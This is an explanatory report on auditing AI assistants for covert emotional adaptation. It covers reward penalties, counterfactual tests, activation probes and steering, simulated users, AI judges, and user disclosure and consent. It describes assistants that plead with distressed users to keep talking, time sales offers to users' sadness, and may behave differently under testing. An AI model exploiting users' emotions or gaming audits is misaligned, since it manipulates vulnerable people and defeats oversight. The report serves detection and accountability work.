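A company can also penalise bad behaviour during training. Suppose it subtracts 1.5 minutes from the reward whenever the assistant pleads with a distressed user. Among flagged users the plea now earns 0.28 × 4.5 + 0.72 × 1, or 1.98 minutes, just below the 2 minutes for a kind ending, so the pleas stop. But if the company improves its classifier so that half of the flagged users are distressed, the plea earns 2.75 minutes and the assistant starts pleading again. The penalty has to be more than 4 minutes to keep working no matter how accurate the classifier becomes.

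The penalty must also target the right behavior. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes penalizing replies whose emotional tone is too similar to the user's, though its suggested settings are theoretical. This penalty would discourage replying "that sounds awful" to bad news, but it might not discourage a cheerful reply that encourages a miserable user to do something reckless.

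Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose instead that a system maximise its reward while keeping the expected total of emotional or ethical harm below a hard limit. The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments, and the system would still be rewarded for engagement and still use an estimate of the user's emotion. Whether the limit worked would depend on how a company calculated the harm. In the worked example, the assistant pleads with 70,000 distressed users out of a million users in total. That averages 0.07 pleas per user, so a limit of 0.1 would allow all of them. If the average were taken over distressed users alone, it would be 0.7, and the same limit would rule out most of the pleas.

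Some evidence suggests that penalties help when combined with other measures. Wei, Desai and colleagues got the best balance between persuasiveness and honesty by telling their models which strategies were acceptable, training them briefly on clean examples, and penalising other strategies. Teaching the models to detect fabrications did not reliably help by itself. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply is also helpful enough, so that a model can't make up for a useless answer with charm.

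The remaining option is to keep emotion estimates away from commercial objectives. The worked example supports this, because without an estimate the plea gained 1.5 minutes and was never worth choosing. This is fairly easy for the timed offer, since a separate program with no access to conversations or mood can decide when to show offers. It can use a fixed schedule or facts such as the renewal date, but it shouldn't use the time of day if people awake at one in the morning are more often distressed.

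Preventing this is much harder in the assistant's own replies, because the model would still infer emotions implicitly after a classifier was deleted. The company would have to stop rewarding the model for minutes of use, return visits or renewals. Removing thumbs up and hearts from the reward as well would be safer, but it would lose useful information about bad answers. A reasonable compromise is to use complaints to find problems for people to investigate, without rewarding the model directly for approval.

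The company can keep the slower voice as long as it bases the assistant's reward on whether callers reach their bank in time, rather than on how long they stay on the line.

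## Auditing a system for hidden emotional adaptation

A company can sincerely say that its assistant only uses people's moods to help them, while the assistant pleads with lonely users at midnight. An examiner therefore has to test the system itself. The audit has five steps:

1. List the signals the product collects, and the measures and experiments that shape its behaviour.
2. From outside, change only a user's apparent emotion and compare how the product responds.
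3. With the company's help, compare the live system with a version that receives no emotional cues.
4. With access to the model, find its internal estimate of the user's emotion, alter it, and see whether the behaviour changes.
5. Follow real users over time to see how they fare.

Anyone with an account can do the second step and part of the first. The rest requires the company's cooperation, which a regulator may have the legal power to demand.

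### Step 1: List the signals, measures and experiments

An outsider can start with the app's privacy policy and the permissions it requests, such as access to the microphone, motion sensors or health data. A permission shows only what the app could collect. The invented assistant needs the microphone for voice mode whether or not it checks the user's voice for signs of sadness.

With the company's help, the examiner can trace each signal to the decisions it affects. For example, an entry in the list might show that the system uses gaps between key presses to calculate a distress score after each message, and that the program that schedules offers reads this score. That is enough to count as a finding, because scheduling offers fairly doesn't require a distress score.

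The list should also include the success measure of every recent A/B test, any breakdown of the results by hour or type of user, and every reward used in training, with its weight. The examiner should ask for the versions that lost as well as the ones that won. If the company chose a pleading goodbye over a kind one because people left sooner after the kind one, the records show that it was selecting for longer conversations.

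An inventory shows the examiner which signals to vary in the next step and which decisions to watch. It can't rule out hidden emotional adaptation, because a language model can infer emotion without any component that would appear on the list.

### Step 2: Change only the apparent emotion

In a counterfactual audit, an examiner sends the same request several times, with the user seeming sad in some versions and calm in others. Everything else stays the same, including the device, location, account age and time of day. The examiner then compares the offers and prices shown, reply length, how readily the assistant agrees with a false statement, and whether it tries to prolong the conversation after the user says goodbye.

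Typing rhythm gives the cleanest test. A script can type "good night" with 220-millisecond gaps between keystrokes in one version, and with 280-millisecond gaps and a few deletions in another. The assistant receives the same finished text both times, so a consistent difference in its replies must come from the typing. Users don't mean to communicate anything through their typing rhythm, so adapting to it without telling them is covert.

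Wording is harder to test because changing the words can change the request. If a user writes that she has been crying all evening, she presumably wants the assistant to take that into account. The examiner should therefore add the emotional sentence to an unrelated request, such as converting cups to grams. The examiner can disregard a kind word in the reply but should look into a different price.

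*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) provides a useful method for voice. It uses synthetic speech to produce 189 sentences with fairly neutral wording, each in two contrasting tones, such as angry and sad, and pairs each tone with a suitable reply. Software that uses only the words can't consistently choose the right reply, because the words are identical. The paper tested AI systems that grade voice assistants, but an examiner could play the same kind of recordings to an assistant.

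People should listen to the recordings before they are used to test an assistant. When seven students chose the better of two replies, they were right only 54% to 72% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. Either the tone was often hard to hear or the better reply was debatable. If an assistant responds identically to two recordings that people can't tell apart, the examiner learns nothing about the assistant. Students did much better (about 89% to 94%) with longer conversations in which the user became frustrated at a particular point, so a realistic conversation may be a better test than a single sentence.

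Replies also vary by chance and in response to trivial changes. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, tested whether AI models behave differently depending on who the user is. The researchers changed only the user's identity and measured, for example, how confident the model was that it would act as it had just said it would. To judge whether the shift for a famous researcher exceeded this kind of variation, they compared it with the shifts among 70 ordinary people.

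An examiner can test for emotional adaptation by comparing the effect of emotional sentences with that of twenty irrelevant ones, such as "I've just had lunch". If "I've had an awful day" changes the system's offers no more than the irrelevant sentences do, there is no evidence of adaptation. The examiner should also choose the measures in advance, because with six measures and four emotions, about one of the 24 comparisons would look significant by chance.

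The audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues is a good model for the practical side. They opened a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that the app's memory of one chat couldn't affect the next, and they analysed only the replies that both coders classified the same way. But the simulated user's emotion never varied, so the audit measured how often apps plead with people in general, not whether they plead more with sad people. Adding a second set of 200 sad goodbyes per app would have tested that.

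If the assistant learns a user's habits over several weeks, a fresh account gives it nothing to adapt to. The examiner should therefore also keep some accounts for a month or more, half of them with a history of bad nights.

### How many conversations the audit needs

Suppose an assistant targets 2% of its users, the share in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, and uses a manipulative tactic in 80% of their chats. The tactic then appears in 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6%, of all chats. The chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen chats is:

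1 − (1 − 0.016)ⁿ

The chance of seeing the tactic at least once reaches 95% after about 186 chats. If the examiner uses a persona that the assistant would target, the chance is 1 − 0.2², or 96%, after two chats.

The examiner usually won't know in advance which persona triggers the tactic, but can try many. Testing 20 personas twice each takes only 40 chats, and gives the same 96% chance of seeing the tactic if just one of them triggers it. To show that the assistant is targeting that persona, the examiner also needs a comparison. If eight out of ten sad users get a plea and none out of ten calm users do, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

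Smaller differences take much more work. Suppose calm users see an upgrade offer in 5% of chats and sad users in 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, the examiner needs about 430 chats in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)²

Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 7.5% rate would take about 1,470 chats in each group. A script can run that many text chats, but the company may notice and block it, which is one reason to ask for the company's cooperation.

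A random sample can miss pleas that are frequent but aimed at a small group of users. If 300 random chats contain no pleas, the examiner can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all chats contain them. But if the assistant targets only 2% of its users, pleas could still appear in up to half of those users' chats.

### Personas that don't resemble users

An examiner can test how a product treats distressed users only if the simulated users behave like distressed people. *PRISM-X* found exaggerated flattery in simulated users, and an assistant might respond to that flattery rather than to their sadness.

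One check is to compare the simulated messages with real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes doing this on several dimensions, including emotion. For emotion, it uses a classifier to label each sentence of the users' messages as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. If 40% of a persona's sentences are labeled sad, but only 5% are in real chats with people who say they are sad, the persona exaggerates sadness. The classifier has the same weaknesses as any other emotion estimate from text, but the comparison is still useful if it makes similar errors on both sets of messages.

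Another, weaker check is to ask people whether a conversation looks real. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), 27 clinicians rated exchanges between chatbots and simulated users with mental health problems. The average realism rating was 4.15 out of 5, and the clinicians called only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial. These ratings are encouraging, but they don't show how often such conversations actually occur.

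The model may also detect that it is being tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot detected the audit, but a model can act on something without mentioning it. Zhong and colleagues found references to the user's identity or the possibility of a test in fewer than 3% of reasoning traces from recent GPT and Claude models, though the models' behaviour still shifted with the user's identity. They warn that tests with invented people may miss behaviour that depends on real people. The best remedy is to base personas on messages from consenting users and compare the results with the company's logs of real conversations.

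### Judges that miss manipulation or imagine it

An audit with thousands of replies will probably use an AI model to grade them, and examiners most need its help with subtle cases. Williams and colleagues found that AI judges recognised blatant harm, such as encouraging drug use, but could miss subtler cases, such as talking people out of a booking.

False alarms are a problem too. Suppose 1.6% of chats contain a manipulative tactic, and a judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. By the same arithmetic as for distressed users, only 23% of the flagged chats would be manipulative.

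The judge can still save time if people read everything it flags, plus a random sample of what it doesn't. But the examiner shouldn't report the judge's count as the rate of manipulation.

Human raters don't agree perfectly either. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the AI judge's ratings of individual replies correlated with clinicians' ratings at 0.49, while two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but that isn't a high standard. Raters agree more easily on narrow questions. In the study by De Freitas and colleagues, coders agreed almost perfectly on whether a reply to a goodbye contained one of six defined tactics, so "Did the reply ask the user to stay?" is a better question for a judge than "Was the reply manipulative?"

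Judging voice conversations is harder still. Miller and colleagues found that some AI judges could match two recordings to two replies, but did much worse when they heard only one recording and had to pick the better reply, which is how an examiner would normally use them. Some judges identified the speaker's emotion, and chose the right reply when told the emotion in writing, but still chose the wrong reply for the same item after hearing the recording. So a good score for recognising emotions isn't enough to show that a model can judge how an assistant responds to them.

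A judge that sees the user's sad message may also rate a clingy reply more leniently or more harshly. The examiner can reduce this bias by showing the judge the calm version of the request with every reply, so that the judge doesn't know which replies went to the sad user.

### What existing tests cover

Most published tests of manipulative design don't vary the user's emotion. DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark, sends chatbots 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of behaviour, including flattery and encouraging users to keep talking. It can show that a model tends to do these things, but a model that flattered only sad people could still do well, because the prompts aren't paired to differ only in the user's mood. Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity missed the targeted harm in Williams and colleagues' experiment for the same reason.

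AI companies also run their own evaluations. In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. This is welcome, but testing how well a model handles conversations with dependent users doesn't show whether it treats the same request differently when the user is sad. A company could fairly easily test both by writing a calm version of each test conversation and comparing the model's replies.

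Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, EIBench, tracks a simulated user's emotion, but in one of its four types of scene it scores a model on building rapport with someone it has just met. An assistant that was good at making lonely people attached to it might do well in those scenes, so an examiner shouldn't treat a high score as evidence of safety.

Weilnhammer and colleagues' SIM-VAIL framework comes closest to what an auditor needs. It creates 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or becoming dependent on the chatbot. An AI model played each user for up to ten turns while trying to draw out a harmful reply. The researchers ran 810 of these conversations with nine chatbots. Concerning behaviour was more common with these users than with a healthy simulated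 user who had the same six aims, and it increased as conversations went on, so an audit that sends only one message could miss much of it.

But even this comparison doesn't isolate adaptation. A chatbot that tells everyone they are right will do little harm to a healthy user and a lot to someone with delusions, even though it treats them the same. SIM-VAIL therefore measures which users are harmed, not whether the system changes its behaviour for them. A regulator may care more about the harm, but harm caused by adaptation needs a different remedy from harm caused by uniform behaviour. Hiding users' emotions from this chatbot wouldn't help, because it doesn't use them to decide what to say.

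The scores also depend somewhat on which models play the user and judge the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest chatbot in the study, with an average score for concerning behaviour of 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10. When the researchers replaced the Claude models in both roles with GPT-5, its score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest.

### Step 3: Remove the emotional cues

With the company's help, the examiner can compare the live system with one that doesn't receive the emotional cues. If the assistant has an emotion classifier, the company can replace its score with a constant. It can also discard the timing and deletions from typed messages, and replace speech with a transcript or a flat synthetic voice reading the same words. It should also remove indirect cues such as the time of day.

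Emotional cues are hardest to neutralise in written words. Another model can rewrite "never mind, it's fine" as "I no longer need help with this", but may also remove something the user meant to say. People should check a sample of the rewritten messages to make sure the requests haven't changed.

The company can first run the comparison on past conversations, without affecting anyone, by giving both versions the same logged messages and comparing their replies. Suppose it replays 1,000 goodbyes from users who had said they were sad. In 62 cases only the live system pleads, and in 12 only the other version does. If the cues made no difference, those 74 cases should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would almost never happen by chance. Using the same messages for both versions removes much of the variation between users, so this test needs fewer conversations than one that compares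 separate groups.

A replay can only test the next reply, because nobody knows what the user would have written after a different reply. To see how whole conversations change, the company has to randomly assign some real users to the version without cues.

If the two versions behave alike, the company has good evidence that the cues it removed don't affect the behaviour it measured. This is much stronger evidence than an engineer's assurance that nobody built an emotion detector. The examiner should still confirm that the cues were gone, for instance by checking whether a classifier trained on the remaining data can tell which users were sad.

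### Step 4: Look inside the model and change what it finds

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. If the activations differ consistently between conversations with sad and calm users, a simple classifier called a probe can learn to tell them apart. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

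Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a conversation whose activations lie further along that direction gets a higher sadness score.

Steering uses such a direction to change the model's behaviour:

h′ = h + αv

The examiner adds a direction v, scaled by α, to the activations while the model writes a reply. Subtracting the sadness direction should make the model respond as if the user were less sad, even though the user's words haven't changed.

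In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues used both techniques to build a dashboard for a chatbot based on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model. Their probes estimated what the model had inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The dashboard showed these estimates beside the conversation, and users could change them to see how the answers changed. In a user study, people liked seeing the estimates. The dashboard helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control.

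The dashboard didn't include emotion, but the same approach can be applied to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues) found that models' representations of emotions inferred from text are concentrated in particular parts of the network, which helps an examiner decide where to look.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) read and altered three open models' representations of 13 user attributes, including emotional state. After real conversations, they asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether she seemed stressed, frustrated, angry, sad, excited or neutral. They then trained a small component to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers. A copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation could reproduce the answers from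 these numbers.

Altering those numbers changed the models' answers about the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, the alteration produced the intended change 78% of the time, while a random change of the same size did so 13% of the time. The effect was weaker in the other two models (51% versus 27%, and 44% versus 15%). In one example, changing the user's inferred income from middle to low made the model suggest cheaper travel. An examiner could change the inferred emotion in the same way and count the offers and pleas.

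Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on scripted examples can perform poorly on natural conversations. They added sentences such as "I don't have much money" to ordinary requests and trained probes to detect them. These probes had a macro-F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar scripted requests but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on them. Part of the gap may arise because the labels for the scripted requests came from the script, while those for the natural conversations came from the model's own answers. Still, a company that shows an examiner a 99% accurate sadness probe should also show how it performs on real chats.

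The same result suggests that a sentence like "I am sad" may affect a model differently from an hour of gloomy conversation, so an examiner running outside tests should try both.

An accurate probe shows that information about emotion is present in the model, but not that changing it would change the text. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about its own probes, which could tell emotions apart very well. A sadness probe can also detect something other than the user's own sadness, such as that of a character in a story the user is writing, or the sympathetic tone the model is about to adopt.

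To test whether the emotion a probe detects contributes to exploitation, the examiner should keep the conversation fixed, change the model's internal estimate of the user's emotion from sad to calm, and measure how often the assistant pleads. As controls, the examiner should also make random internal changes of equal size and change the model's estimate of something unrelated, such as the user's continent. If only the emotion change reduces the pleading, the model's estimate of the user's emotion is probably helping to cause it.

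Even then, the examiner should be careful about attributing the effect to emotion alone. When Holmov and colleagues altered one attribute in Llama, the model's answers about the other attributes changed 37% of the time on average. Making a user seem less sad might also make her seem richer or better educated, which could affect the offers she sees. The experiments also covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a commercial assistant may use a much larger one.

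Failing to find a representation of the user's emotion is weak evidence that the system isn't adapting to it. The model may encode the emotion in a way that a linear probe can't detect, or it may draw on the user's earlier words as needed instead of keeping a running estimate. If the previous steps showed that sad users get different offers, a failed probe is no reason to dismiss that result.

Examiners can also probe a model's activations for signs of what it is about to do. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes a chat interface that reads six of the model's own traits, including empathy and toxicity, from its activations and updates the scores at every turn. The paper reports that, in a study of 246 people, the display made participants better at judging how the model's behaviour was drifting. An examiner could use such scores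 to see whether a model becomes more sycophantic as a user becomes sadder. The scores might reveal changes that are hard to see in the replies, though they need the same checks as any other probe.

### Step 5: Follow real users

The earlier steps can show that the assistant treats sad users differently, but the company has to study users' lives to learn whether this leaves them worse off. It should randomly assign users to the live system or the version without emotional cues and follow both groups for several months. At the start, it should ask everyone what they want from the assistant and how much time they want to spend on it. Later, it can compare those answers with their actual use and ask about their sleep, friendships and any purchases they regret.

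The analysis has to include people who stop using the app. If the pleas drive away the users they upset most, a survey of those who remain will make the assistant look harmless.

It should also report results separately for distressed users, and identify them by asking users whether they are distressed rather than relying on the company's classifier. Suppose emotional adaptation raises the share of distressed users who regret a purchase from 5% to 10%, and has no effect on anyone else. A study of people who say they are distressed would need about 430 people in each group to detect that increase. But only 28% of the users flagged by the earlier classifier are distressed, so among flagged users the share would rise from 5% to 6.4%, and detecting that would take about 4,300 people in each group.

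The product will probably change during the study. Zhong and colleagues made their experiment repeatable by keeping the same software version throughout and the same date that the software reported to the model. They also found that effects didn't steadily grow or shrink from one model version to the next, so finding no hidden adaptation in one version is weak evidence about its successor.

An examiner can't prevent updates to a commercial assistant over three months, but can record the version and date of every conversation. The examiner can also alternate the sad and calm versions of each test on the same days, so that an update affects both equally. Repeating a fixed set of perhaps a hundred paired conversations after every update can show when the behaviour changes. Some of the pairs should stay secret, because a company that knows all of them can train its assistant to pass.

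### Telling exploitation from legitimate adaptation

A system that treats sad and calm users differently isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. The slower voice would fail a test that required identical treatment. For each difference, the examiner should consider how it might benefit the user, and then check whether that explanation fits the evidence.

| What sad users get | A reason that would benefit them | How to check it |
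| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter replies | They are easier to take in | Do sad users finish their task as often as calm users do? |
| More agreement | The assistant is being tactful | Does it also agree with false or harmful statements? |
| Questions after saying goodbye | The assistant is checking that they are safe | Do the questions concern safety, and stop once the user says she is fine? |
| More upgrade offers | The extra features would help them | Do those who buy still want the upgrade a week later? |

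The most informative requests are those where the user's and the company's interests conflict. The examiner can have sad and calm personas ask how to cancel their subscriptions, whether the cheaper plan would be enough, or how to get to bed on time. An assistant that adapts for the user's benefit should help the sad persona cancel at least as readily as the calm one. If the assistant comforts the sad persona and then changes the subject, the comfort probably serves the company.

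The examiner can also vary what the company stands to gain by giving the same sad persona two accounts, one with a subscription that renews tomorrow and one that is paid up for a year. Real concern for a lonely user shouldn't depend on her renewal date. If the assistant is equally warm on both accounts but pleads only on the first, the company should have to explain why.

Some differences will remain ambiguous. A sad user may have longer conversations because she wants company, and she may be glad of them. The examiner should then look at the reward that produced the behaviour and at how users fare in the long run, and ask the company to run the assistant without that reward for a few weeks. If sad users' conversations stay long and they still say they are glad of them, the examiner can reasonably accept the difference.

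## Designing disclosure and consent

An adaptation can pass every step of an audit and still be covert. Suppose tests confirm that the assistant slows its voice only to help panicking callers. The company still has to decide whether to tell callers that the assistant listens for panic, and whether to ask for their consent first. Disclosure is an appealing first remedy because it is easy. It can protect people, but experiments so far suggest that it does so mainly when they learn what the system is trying to achieve.

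### What to tell users

The company can disclose the signal it reads, the state it infers, the change in behaviour that follows, and the goal that the change serves. A notice can leave out most of this and still be accurate:

> We may use information about your interactions, including device and usage data, to personalise and improve your experience.

A company that timed its sales offers to users' sadness could publish this sentence without lying. Nobody could guess from it that "usage data" includes the pauses between keystrokes, or that "improve" might mean selling more upgrades. A better notice would cover all four points:

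> The assistant guesses whether you are upset from your words, typing speed and tone of voice. Most of its guesses that someone is upset are wrong. When it guesses that you are upset, it speaks more slowly and gives shorter answers to make them easier to follow. We do not use these guesses to time offers or to keep you in the app longer. In Settings, you can see, correct or delete the guesses, or turn this feature off. Turning it off will not change your price or remove other features.

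The disclosure should admit error because 72% of the users the company's classifier flags are not distressed, and people might otherwise assume that the software knows how they feel. The sentence about offers matters most, since users learn from it what the guesses are for and an examiner can test whether it is true. A company that does use the guesses to time its offers would have to say so in the same place, and should drop the feature if it would be embarrassed to.

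Disclosure is harder when the adaptation emerged from training and nobody at the company can describe it, but the company still knows what it rewarded. "We trained the assistant to keep conversations going" is a useful disclosure even if nobody knows which moods the assistant responds to.

### When to tell them, and in what form

Disclosure usually happens at sign-up, which is probably the worst time for it. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) describe in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* how dense legal language overwhelms people, who then agree hastily to terms they don't understand. New users also don't yet know what they will confide. Disclosure at the first use of a feature is better, because someone who has just switched on voice mode, for example, has a reason to care what it does with their voice.

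Disclosure is most informative, but also most awkward, at the moment the assistant adapts. If the assistant told every flagged user "You seem upset", it would usually be wrong. It would do better to mention the signal and the change it made, as in "You're typing more slowly than usual, so I've kept this short." The user can then judge whether she is upset or typing slowly for another reason, such as holding a cup of tea.

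The form of disclosure also matters. An icon beside a reply takes almost no attention, but it doesn't explain the goal of the adaptation unless the user taps it. A live display can show the current estimate of the user's emotion, like the dashboard that helped people notice biased answers. A log lets users check later what happened, for example that the assistant judged them upset and then showed them an offer. It suits people who were too distressed to read a notice at the time, though many users will never open it.

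Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of their warning system. Participants read the small tags under the chatbot's messages and sometimes opened the explanations behind them, but they rarely used a side panel that listed everything at once. Some saw the first warning before they had finished reading the reply it was about. The researchers settled on one compulsory notice, followed by tags and optional detail. The participants were a small group of highly educated volunteers, but the design seems sensible for the assistant too.

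### Whether labels and warnings reduce persuasion

The simplest disclosure is to tell people that a message comes from AI, but this does very little to reduce its persuasive effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Nearly 95% of those given the AI label believed it. The arguments moved opinion by about 10 points out of 100 on average, and the label made no significant difference.

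Other findings are more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written than when they carried a human's name. In another, any penalty for disclosing AI authorship was minimal when the messages suited the reader's personality. But people's ratings of a message's persuasiveness don't necessarily measure how much it changes their opinions, so the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, which found no change in opinion, deserves more weight.

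Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a prominent AI label with a fuller disclosure. They had 1,500 UK adults chat with the same bot, which argued for a policy. One group saw no label, another saw the label, and a third saw the label plus the bot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

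| What people saw | Average rise in support (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% to 99% said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People did learn something new from the aim and instructions, and they argued back more as a result. They didn't become noticeably angrier or cut the conversation short.

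This is the best evidence for disclosing the goal, but it has limits. The third group simultaneously learned the bot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim, so nobody knows which of these mattered. The effect may fade once people have seen the same notice many times. The disclosure was also truthful because researchers wrote it, whereas a company would write its own, which might not be truthful. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

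Companies also have a reason to avoid the disclosure that works, which states the bot's aim. People who saw it thought the campaign behind the bot had used less acceptable methods, and they supported stronger penalties for the campaign. The plain AI label had neither effect, so a company that can choose its own wording will probably choose the label.

### Warnings about personalised messages

The assistant's timed offer is personalised, so warnings about tailored advertising may be a closer comparison. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 666, 432 and 669 people. Each person saw 15 political adverts. Ten matched the person's score on openness to experience, a personality trait, and five of those ten came with a pop-up warning that the style seemed tailored to appeal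 to them.

People rated the matched adverts 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive than the others on a five-point scale. The pop-up warning, which people had to close before they could continue, lowered the ratings by 0.03 to 0.06 points, and only the largest of these reductions was statistically significant. Carrella and colleagues call the effect practically equivalent to zero. That slightly understates it, because the advantage of matching was itself small and the pop-up removed between 12% and 37% of it, though most of the advantage remained.

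People may have taken the warning as a recommendation, since an advert "tailored to appeal to you" sounds like a good advert. They had also knowingly answered the personality questions, so the targeting may not have seemed sneaky. Both points apply to the assistant. Users could easily see a badge reading "adapted to your mood" as a feature, and a user who had switched on mood tracking herself might not be suspicious of an offer based on it.

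### Warnings during a conversation

The most encouraging result comes from a study of DISARM, a chat interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Smith and colleagues built it and tested it on 488 people in the United States. Each person chose a question to ask on a topic about which they held no strong belief, then exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot secretly instructed to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions.

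About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The rest received a compulsory notice after the chatbot's third reply, which warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in that reply. From then on, a small tag appeared under each manipulative reply. Users could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name and the hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

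People without DISARM moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The plausible range for this difference is about 8 to 16 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. People with DISARM also rated the advice as more biased and were less inclined to believe the chatbot had good intentions.

A product could not easily copy this. DISARM could identify the chatbot's tactic because the chatbot wrote a plan before each reply and the interface read it. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. A company can similarly read its own written rules, but there may be no written plan for behaviour that emerged from training.

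The study also lacked a comparison with an honest chatbot. The notice that the chatbot could be manipulative might have made people better at spotting manipulation, or it might only have made them trust everything less. If it led people to reject good advice from an honest assistant, it would also do harm. The researchers could test this by showing the notice to people talking to a harmless chatbot.

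### Noticing influence and resisting it

People can notice that something is influencing them and still go along with it. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021) reports that filling in a short questionnaire about their own personality made people up to 26 percentage points more accurate at spotting adverts aimed at them. But as Carrella and colleagues point out, the study measured only detection, so nobody knows whether the adverts persuaded those people any less.

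DISARM's warnings also changed users' opinion of the chatbot's intentions more than their willingness to follow its advice. Users went along with the chatbot without any pushback in 40.5% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than one in twenty. Smith and colleagues cite research in which disclosing a bias backfired because people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Something similar could happen with the plea to stay if a lonely user felt rude about leaving an assistant that had just said it was trying to keep her there.

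None of these experiments disclosed an inferred emotion, and disclosure may work less well for emotions. A warning can give someone a reason to doubt an argument, but it can't make her less sad. If sadness makes people impatient, she may read the notice, understand it and buy the upgrade anyway.

Even if disclosure worked as well as it did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, the timed offer could remain profitable, unless it put enough people off the product altogether. Suppose an honest notice halved the effect of distress on sales, so that distressed users accepted 5% of offers instead of 6%, while everyone else still accepted 4%. Making 250,000 offers to flagged users would then bring in about 600 more sales than making them to unflagged users, down from 1,200 without the notice.

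### What people say they want

*On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024) reports on ten focus groups with 46 people in the UK in 2021 and a survey of 2,068 UK adults in summer 2022. The focus groups discussed everyday stories about emotion-reading technology. People liked content that was fun, relevant or helpful, but they worried about systems that secretly exploit weaknesses. In an example very close to the timed offer, one man worried that a toy that noticed a child struggling to read could use the chance to sell the parents another product.

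The survey asked about a toy that would respond to the emotion in a child's voice. Opinion was split on whether this sounded like fun, with 38% comfortable, 34% uncomfortable and 28% unsure. But 68% were concerned about where the emotion data would go and who, such as advertisers, could use it, and 63% were concerned about what the toy might say or advise. So a fair number of people seem to accept the adaptation but worry about its purpose, which is another reason for a notice to state the goal.

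Age made the largest difference. Among people aged 25 to 34, 48% were comfortable with the toy, compared with 31% of those aged 75 and over.

These figures are a rough guide at best. People can easily agree with a statement that begins "I would have concerns", and some statements combined several worries. In the survey's other question about manipulation, only 19% of people were comfortable with the use of deepfakes and automated accounts to promote political causes. Bakir and colleagues admit that the phrase "digital manipulation tools" may have made the answers more negative, and neither technology needs to estimate anyone's mood. The survey also predates ChatGPT and had no question about what people would want from an assistant of their own.

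### Why consent is difficult

Consent gives people a choice as well as information, but their answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. Carrella and colleagues describe an "acceptability gap", in which people find personalised services more acceptable than the collection of personal data those services require. A company would therefore probably get more agreement by asking "Would you like replies that suit you?" than by asking "May we estimate your mood?", although only the second question describes what the user is agreeing to.

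Emotion adds four difficulties of its own.

**A user's emotional state may impair her consent.** The assistant shouldn't ask a sad user at one in the morning whether it may adapt to her sadness. Waiting until she seems calm would require it to estimate her mood before she has consented. A simpler rule is to ask at a fixed time, such as noon on her second day of use. A "no" would take effect immediately, but a "yes" would take effect the next day so that she has time to change her mind.

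**Refusing may mean losing too much.** If the only way to refuse mood estimation is to cancel, a user who depends on the assistant for company has little real choice. The company should let her refuse it and keep every feature that works without it, at the same price.

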